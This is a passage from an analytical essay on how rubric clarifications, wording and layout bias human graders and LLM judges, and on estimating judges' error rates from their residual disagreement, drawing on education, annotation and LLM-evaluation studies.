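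The scores for individual criteria suggest why. The polished essay cited no sources, yet graders gave it 8.65 of 15 points for citations, almost as many as the 9.29 they gave the essay that did cite sources. The polished essay came out 9.4 points ahead overall, and mechanics accounted for only 2.5 of them. Graders seem to have let their overall impression influence every criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect. (These scores include many more graders of the polished essay than the table above, which the paper doesn't explain.)

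This is weak evidence that the rubric itself caused bias. Education students had already preferred the polished essay without the rubric. Graders also always used the rubric second, and rereading the essays may have drawn their attention to the errors. There is stronger evidence that giving mechanics a low weight didn't prevent it from influencing the other criteria.

Training fixed part of the problem. In a follow-up study, *Assessing the Assessment*, Lovorn and Rezaei (2011) gave 55 current and future teachers a two-hour workshop on rubrics, then had each of them grade one of the two essays.

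| Essay | Average, untrained | Average, trained | Spread, untrained | Spread, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, doesn't answer | 68.2 | 67.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| Answers, with errors | 58.8 | 83.1 | 14.9 | 9.5 |

For the essay with errors, the spread fell and the average rose to the high grade that the researchers thought it deserved. For the polished essay, training more than halved the variance, but the average hardly moved, as trained graders gave it 4.8 fewer points for citations and 5.2 more for organization. If that essay deserved a low grade, as the researchers believed, the bias remained. A researcher who measured only the spread would have reported success for both essays.

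The trained and untrained graders were different people and had not been randomly assigned. The workshop also covered common grading biases, so practice with rubrics may not explain the improvement. Trained graders gave the essay with 20 errors 7.2 of 10 points for mechanics, compared with 4.5 from untrained graders. The higher score may reflect a halo effect.

Specific criteria can also reduce bias. In an experiment with two identical second-grade writing samples, teachers who used a general grade-level scale gave better marks when they believed the author was white rather than Black. The difference almost disappeared when teachers used a rubric with specific criteria. Such criteria probably help most against biases unrelated to the text, because graders must justify each score with something in the text.

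### Detail that a model adds

An editor may ask a language model to expand a short criterion. In the *ResearchRubrics* project, experts wrote all 2,593 criteria by hand. Sharma and colleagues then tested adding a few short examples in parentheses and, separately, having a model rewrite each criterion with extra qualifiers and examples. The table shows how well a model judge's yes-or-no verdicts matched those of human experts, measured by the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". Tossing a coin would score about 0.5.

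| Reports from | Expert criteria, no examples | With short examples | Rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Google | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

The short examples helped slightly, but the rewrites brought the judge's performance close to chance. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewrites changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. Dev and colleagues' expanded rubrics, which greatly increased error on harmful requests, may have failed for the same reason.

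These figures show that the judge became less accurate, but not whether it became stricter or more lenient, because Sharma and colleagues don't report how often it said "yes" before and after the rewrites. Extra qualifiers presumably make a criterion harder to meet. If so, the rewrites biased the judge against all three systems, and their pass rates would be lower afterward.

### Wording and layout

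The way a rubric presents its criteria can also change verdicts. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests this by reversing the numbers assigned to a rubric's levels while keeping each level's definition. A judge that followed the definitions would give the same verdicts once the scores were converted back. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement between the original and reversed versions was never higher than agreement between two runs of the original, and every judge was affected to some degree. Someone who renumbers a scale while clarifying it could therefore mistake the effect of the new numbers for the effect of the clarification.

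In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a judge's verdicts on medical answers from the text of the HealthBench criteria alone. The classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, where 50% is chance. Criteria that were longer or contained words such as "not" and "fail" tended to get more negative verdicts. This may reflect difficulty rather than bias, since a criterion that demands a specific drug and dose is harder to meet than one that asks for general advice.

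The researchers tested whether the judge followed the criteria by having another model reverse the meaning of each criterion while the answer stayed the same. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. In most of the remaining cases, the judge failed the answer under both versions. Some of these double failures may be correct, since an answer that never mentions a dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose". A stricter test would use exact negations, such as "does not give the correct dose", because every answer meets either a criterion or its exact negation.

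The judge in these tests was Qwen2.5 7B, a small and old model that struggled even with a simpler task. Given one answer written to meet a criterion and another written to violate it, the model told them apart correctly in 37.7% of pairs and got them the wrong way round in 17.8%. Guessing at random on each answer would give 25% for both figures. The results are therefore weak evidence about current judges, but the reversal test is easy to repeat on them.

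A rubric's layout can affect people too. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, studied a writing test in Western Australia. Each year, about 200 raters scored roughly 87,000 stories on nine criteria, most of which had the same number of levels. The total scores bunched around 9, 18 and 27, because many students got nearly all ones, all twos or all threes. The bunching persisted when nine different people scored each story, one criterion each, so a halo effect could not fully explain it. Removing overlap between the criteria's descriptions reduced the bunching only a little.

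The bunching disappeared when the test's designers gave each criterion only as many levels as they could distinguish in about 100 sample stories. Paragraphing got three levels, for example, and vocabulary got seven. The old layout had probably pushed the scores for a student's stronger and weaker skills closer together. Yet the old rubric scored slightly higher on an index of internal consistency (0.96, against 0.94), so a developer relying on that index would have kept the worse version.

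*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a rubric produces biased verdicts, the bias can carry over into models trained on those verdicts.

### How to detect bias

Agreement statistics don't show the direction in which verdicts moved. To see it, a researcher can sort the outputs by type and count the changes each way. Here is an invented example:

| Type of output | Number | Changed from fail to pass | Changed from pass to fail | Net change |
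|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 100 | 14 | 4 | +10 points |
| Short answers | 100 | 4 | 14 | −10 points |
| All | 200 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The overall pass rate is unchanged, but the clarification has moved the pass rates for long and short answers 20 points apart. If the outputs are independent, the 95% interval for that gap is about 9 to 31 points. The researcher should subtract any gap that appears in the control group with unchanged instructions or a placebo edit. It also helps to choose the output types in advance, based on the edit's likely side effects, because if the researcher compares enough types, some will show a gap by chance.

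A gap does not always indicate bias, since the old rubric may have been unfair to long answers. Researchers can settle the question by constructing outputs so that they know which should score higher. Rezaei and Lovorn constructed two essays, but these differed in both content and polish. It would be better to use four versions, with a good and a bad answer each written with and without spelling errors. If spelling errors affect the score for content more after a clarification, the clarification has introduced bias.

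Another test is to have two people clarify the same instructions independently, each working from the original text and the same statement of its purpose. Comparable groups of judges then apply the two versions to the same outputs. If, for example, judges agree 90% of the time when they use the same version but only 70% of the time when they use different ones, much of their agreement depends on who wrote the clarification.

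The gap between the two versions also helps estimate the size of the bias. If the authors' biases are independent, average zero and have the same typical size, the expected squared difference between them is twice the square of that size. A difference of 1 point between the groups' average scores, beyond what chance would produce, therefore suggests a typical bias of about 0.7 points. One pair of authors gives only a crude estimate, and the method misses any assumption that both authors share, which is likely to include many assumptions when the same language model writes both clarifications.

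Before judging starts, people who know the purpose of a rubric can check its content. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) cites a 1975 method in which a panel rates whether each item is essential. The panel should also say what is missing, since rating the existing items can't reveal an omission. For model-written checklists, *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) requires each item to quote the task word for word and finalizes the list before anyone sees the outputs. This makes invented requirements easier to spot, although the model can still misread the words it quotes.

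The user should make the final check if the clarification describes what the user wanted, and the developer should make it if the clarification explains the developer's own standard. Reading the new text isn't enough, because a rule can sound right and still have effects that its author didn't expect. The reviewer should also see a sample of outputs whose verdicts changed, from each type and in both directions, with the old and new verdicts unlabeled and in random order. Suppose the reviewer prefers the old verdict on 15 of 20 short answers. A reviewer who was equally likely to prefer either verdict would choose the old one 15 or more times only about 2% of the time. The clarification is therefore probably biased in how it treats short answers, even if the reviewer likes most of its other effects.

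## What the remaining disagreement says about judges' errors

Judges may still disagree about some outputs after a clarification has passed these checks. That disagreement may not all be judge error, even though the instructions are now clear. If it were, a developer could use it to estimate how often judges are wrong without paying for reference labels.

### From disagreement to an error rate

This inference holds only under four conditions. The clarification must cover the disputed outputs, the judges must have read and applied it, and each output must have one right verdict under the clarified text. The judges' errors must also be independent, meaning that a mistake by one judge on an output doesn't make a mistake by the other on that output more likely.

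If all four hold, and two judges each err at a rate e on yes-or-no verdicts, they disagree whenever exactly one of them errs:

disagreement = 2e(1 − e)

Residual disagreement of 18% then implies an error rate of 10%, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An error rate of 90% would produce the same disagreement, so the estimate also assumes that judges are usually right. The estimate changes little if the judges are not equally accurate. If one errs on 5% of outputs and the other on 14.4%, they also disagree on 18%, and their average error rate is 9.7%.

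Now suppose both judges are wrong on the same tenth of the outputs, perhaps because they misread the same rule. They err independently on the other nine-tenths, as before.

| | Independent errors only | Shared errors on a tenth of outputs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 18% | 16.2% |
| Error rate implied by the formula | 10% | 8.9% |
| True error rate | 10% | 19% |

The true error rate has almost doubled, but the estimate has gone down. The remaining disagreement can't reveal errors that judges share, and the correlations between model judges' errors showed that they share many.

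If every output has one right verdict, exactly one of the two judges is wrong on each disputed output, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. In the example with shared errors, that minimum is 8.1%. The minimum doesn't hold if some disputed outputs have no single right verdict. For example, if 36% of outputs are still ambiguous and the judges split on half of those, they disagree on 18% of outputs without either making a mistake.

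### Asking annotators to review their own labels

One way to find the errors among disputed labels is to ask people whether they still stand by the labels they gave. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences. For each pair, they decided whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false, or did neither. They could choose several labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it.

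A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still endorsed their own explanation. By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels (14.7%) were errors.

In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "false" because the text mentions cents, not dollars. After other annotators had pointed out that the text gives only the lowest price, this annotator rejected their own explanation in the review. The label therefore counts as an error, although two of the other three annotators accepted it.

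The amount of error depends heavily on who decides:

| Labels included | Number | Labels beyond one per pair | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 878 | 378 | 0.35 |
| Those their own authors endorsed | 749 | 249 | 0.50 |
| Those most of the other annotators endorsed | 642 | 142 | 0.69 |

Going by the authors' own reviews, about a third of the extra labels were mistakes. Going by the other annotators' reviews, it was 62%. (Both shares would be slightly lower if some pairs lost all their labels.)

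Annotators who review their own labels can overlook their mistakes, or give up a defensible reading after seeing that others disagree. Other annotators can reject a valid reading because it is unusual, and removing labels that most people reject raises agreement almost automatically. No group reviewed its own labels without seeing anyone else's, so some of the changes may be retest variation.

The sentence pairs came from a collection chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed, so 14.7% is not a typical error rate. But that selection makes the pairs a good test of whether disagreements are mostly mistakes, and many of the disagreements remained after both reviews.

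The study also shows why it is risky to assume the dissenter is wrong. A hundred crowdworkers had labeled the same pairs for an earlier project. Of the 100 labels with the least support from those crowdworkers, only 35 were errors. That is more than twice the error rate for all labels, but in most cases the person who gave the unpopular label stood by it.

### Flipped verdicts on clear cases

Errors are easier to identify when ambiguity can't explain them. If a case is clear and a new wording of the policy means the same as the old one, a judge that changes its verdict must have been wrong at least once. Weng and colleagues used their equivalent rewordings of a policy to look for such changes in safety judges.

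A judge sometimes changes its verdict even when the instructions stay the same. The baseline is how often this happened across three identical runs. If verdicts change more often than that after the instructions are clarified, the excess is due to the new wording.

In one of the benchmarks, a set of recorded actions by AI agents, each case has two human labels, one under a strict safety standard and one under a lenient one. A case is clear if the two labels match, so "clear" means that the verdict doesn't depend on how strict the standard is. The case could still be ambiguous in some other way, and the human labels could be wrong.

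Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of all flips occurred on clear cases after a rewording that kept the meaning. Weng and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because some rewordings moved exceptions to the front of the policy, which may have changed the emphasis. Without those rewordings, the range is 15% to 34%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the five judges, had no excess flips, since its flip rate was 0.8 points below its baseline, but 31% of its flips were on clear cases after a rewording that kept the meaning.

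That 31% is less serious than it sounds, because it is a share of all flips, including those that would have happened anyway. In the sample used for most of the judges, two-thirds of the cases with both human labels were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewording kept the meaning. Random flips would therefore fall on clear cases with meaning-preserving rewordings about 40% of the time (2/3 × 3/5). GPT-5.6 Sol's flips look like ordinary instability, with no sign that the wording misled it.

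Excess flips on clear cases are better evidence, because they leave out the flips that reruns would produce:

| Judge | Excess flips on clear cases | Excess flips on ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.7% | 3.3% |

All three figures for clear cases are small but significantly above zero, and they are close to those for ambiguous cases. These judges also make errors where the standard is clear, so a researcher can't assume that the disputes left after a clarification are about ambiguous cases.

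A stable verdict can also be wrong. Weng and colleagues describe a case in which an agent correctly refuses a clearly illegal request. The judge called this unsafe under the original policy and in all three reruns, then called it safe after an irrelevant exception was moved to the front of the policy. They rightly count the flip as a failure of the judge. But if the agent was right to refuse, "safe" is the correct verdict, and the reruns only repeated the judge's original error.

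### When the question leaves something out

A clarification may cover the rubric but not the gaps in the user's request. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) studied 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether responses to medical questions met given criteria. Each case was one response judged on one criterion, nearly always by two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

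For some questions, physicians had recorded in a separate process whether anything was uncertain and whether more information could resolve it. The last column of the table shows the result of the two-judge formula.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Disagreement | Error rate implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 7.1% |
| Only medical uncertainty that more information wouldn't resolve | 2,376 | 13.4% | 7.2% |
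| Some that more information would resolve | 3,420 | 28.0% | 16.8% |

Physicians probably disagreed more on questions that left something out because they filled the gap with different assumptions, as judges did with the request about coffee. Taken literally, the formula implies that physicians make more than twice as many mistakes on such questions, which is less plausible. Physicians did not disagree more on unsettled medical questions, perhaps because they can agree that a good response should admit the uncertainty.

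This doesn't prove that clarification would help, because nobody supplied the missing information and had the responses judged again. Questions with gaps may also be harder in other ways. Even if filling every gap brought disagreement down to 13.2%, it would remove only about 31% of the disagreement in these cases. The rest could come from judges' errors or from vague criteria, since "no uncertainty" describes only the question, not the rubric.

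A few careless physicians can't explain much of the remaining disagreement. Differences in physicians' overall leniency account for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and dropping the votes of seven outliers changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points. These results are also consistent with all physicians making mistakes at similar rates.

The criteria account for another 15.8% of the variance. The remaining 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between good and bad responses on which they agreed, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case itself. They interpret all of it as noise in how individual physicians judged particular cases, which overstates the noise. With two judges, the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11 here. That is roughly 61% of the total variance of 0.18.

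No physician judged the same case twice, so it is unknown how much of this is retest variation. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest it could be 20% to 40% of the unexplained part. They base this on a study in which pathologists repeated only 53% of their own diagnoses of a borderline type of breast biopsy.

### Disputes that discussion can settle

When judges disagree, discussion lets one point out what another has overlooked. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested whether discussion separates mistakes from real differences of interpretation. They put crowdworkers who disagreed into chat groups, mostly of three people. Some groups discussed whether a product review was sarcastic, with no definition of sarcasm. Others discussed whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, with a written definition. After two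 rounds of discussion, each worker privately chose a label or "irresolvable". A dispute counted as resolved if everyone in the group chose the same label.

Groups were less likely to resolve a dispute when their members blamed it on subjectivity, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. This fits the idea that discussion removes mistakes and leaves ambiguity. But after accounting for the reasons members gave, groups were no less likely to resolve disputes about sarcasm than disputes about places. People can evidently agree on an answer without a settled definition. They also had an incentive to agree, because the researchers offered a bonus for each case the whole group answered correctly.

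Groups sometimes agreed on the wrong label. Among the resolved disputes with a reference label, the agreed label was more likely to be wrong when members thought the case needed expertise they lacked. A researcher who treats every resolved dispute as a corrected error would count some new errors as corrections.

Two smaller groups of workers reconsidered their labels without discussion, one of them after seeing how others had voted. Neither group became detectably more accurate, while workers who discussed the cases did. The two groups had only 24 and 26 people, so a small improvement could have gone undetected. Still, the result suggests that workers repeat some errors when they reread a case and correct them only when someone explains the mistake. In a retest with unchanged instructions, they would give the same verdicts again, and a researcher could easily mistake these errors for considered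 differences of interpretation.

The same experiment shows that people may not apply a rule even when it is clear. The instructions for the task about places told workers not to make inferences from missing information, but 49% of workers still named missing context as a likely source of disagreement before the discussion, and 24% did afterwards.

### Does disagreement after a pilot have to be genuine?

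The way votes split might suggest whether the remaining disagreement is genuine. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of seven labeling tasks. For each task, ten annotators labeled about 50 pilot items and raised questions, and the researchers revised the guidelines to remove the ambiguities this exposed. Five annotators then independently labeled each of 1,500 items.

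Ke and colleagues conclude that the remaining disagreement reflects the difficulty of the items rather than unclear guidelines. They argue that unclear guidelines would have caused much more random disagreement, whereas the five annotators all gave different labels on only about 1% of items.

But five different labels would be rare under any of the explanations. An ambiguous rule usually has two reasonable readings and so produces two labels. People with different values would also tend to split into two or three groups. If each annotator is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least four of the five are wrong on fewer than 0.05% of items, and their errors would also have to differ to give five labels. Five different labels would be common only if the annotators were close to guessing. Five random choices among 31 categories, the number in one of the tasks, would all differ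 71% of the time.

Three of the tasks have only two or three possible labels, so five votes can't all differ. But one of these tasks contributes 1.1% to the average, so the count must also include ties, such as a 2–2–1 split.

Ke and colleagues' own example of a difficult item looks like a gap in the guidelines. Three annotators classified a bill from a tea house as "Food & Dining" and two as "Culture & Leisure". The guidelines assign beverages to the first category and leisure venues, such as bars and chess rooms, to the second. Stating which rule takes priority would settle the dispute. The pilot was supposed to find such overlaps, but 50 items can't test all 465 pairs of the 31 categories. Ke and colleagues also acknowledge that categories may overlap and that guidelines can hardly cover every case, which is difficult to reconcile with their conclusion.

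The full distribution of votes is more informative. For a medical privacy task with two possible labels, the published figures are enough to work out how often the five annotators split each way. The last column shows the splits expected if every annotator erred at random on 14% of items, which would give the same overall disagreement.

| Split | Observed | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|
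| Five to none | 49% | 47% |
| Four to one | 31% | 39% |
| Three to two | 20% | 15% |

There are more three-to-two splits than there would be if judges were equally likely to make an error on every item. The disagreement must be concentrated on certain items, but the votes don't show whether this is because the guidelines are ambiguous about those items or because the items are hard and people make more mistakes on them.

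The choice of explanation affects how the benchmark scores models. A model's label counts as correct if at least two of the five annotators gave it. In the privacy task, either answer therefore counts as correct on a fifth of the items. That is reasonable if both answers are defensible, but if two annotators made the same mistake, a model gets credit for repeating it.

### Retests and reference labels that separate the causes

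The causes differ in what should end a dispute:

| Cause of the dispute | What should end it |
|---|---|
| A passing slip | Judging again with the same instructions |
| A stable mistake | Showing the judge the fact or rule they missed |
| Remaining ambiguity | Telling both judges which reading to use |
| Different values | Asking what the rule requires, separately from what the judge prefers |

To use these differences, a researcher can randomly assign disputed outputs to the four treatments. The outputs judged again under the same instructions are the control. Judges should also write down how they interpret the rule before they see anyone else's answer. If two judges used the same interpretation but reached different verdicts, at least one probably misapplied it. If their interpretations differed, each can judge the output again using the other's interpretation, and if their verdicts swap,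 the dispute was about the instructions.

Judges who are shown a fact they missed may change their verdicts just because the explanation sounds confident. To test for this, the researcher can include some explanations that are plausible but wrong. If judges change their verdicts as often after the wrong explanations as after the correct ones, the changes are not evidence of corrected mistakes.

None of these retests can find errors on which the judges agree. For that, the researcher needs reference labels for a random sample of the agreed verdicts. If D is the rate of disagreement and w is the share of agreed verdicts that are wrong, the average error rate of two judges is

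error rate = D/2 + (1 − D) × w

In the example with shared errors, the judges agree on 838 of every 1,000 outputs and are both wrong on 109 of those, so w is 13%. The formula gives 0.081 + 0.838 × 0.13, or 19%, which is the true error rate. It doesn't assume that the judges' errors are independent. It also doesn't require reference labels for the disputed outputs, because exactly one of the two judges is wrong on each of them. Finding out which judge is better does require those labels. With 200 reference labels for agreed verdicts, the 95% interval for the error rate would be about 15% to 23%.

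The formula assumes that each output has one right verdict. People who supply reference labels should therefore be able to mark both verdicts as acceptable, and the researcher should report those outputs separately. At least two people should label each output without seeing the judges' verdicts or each other's. If they also disagree, the clarified text may still have a gap. The labelers should also learn the intended reading from whoever set the standard, or they may misread the text the same way the judges did.

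Reference labels can't settle a dispute about values when the purpose of the judging is to record what people think. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), a position paper on data labeling, examines approaches that treat disagreement among annotators as useful information instead of a problem to minimize. Even when the developer has set a rule, judges who are asked only which answer is better may disagree because one follows the rule and another follows their own preference, and their verdicts will look like any other unresolved dispute.
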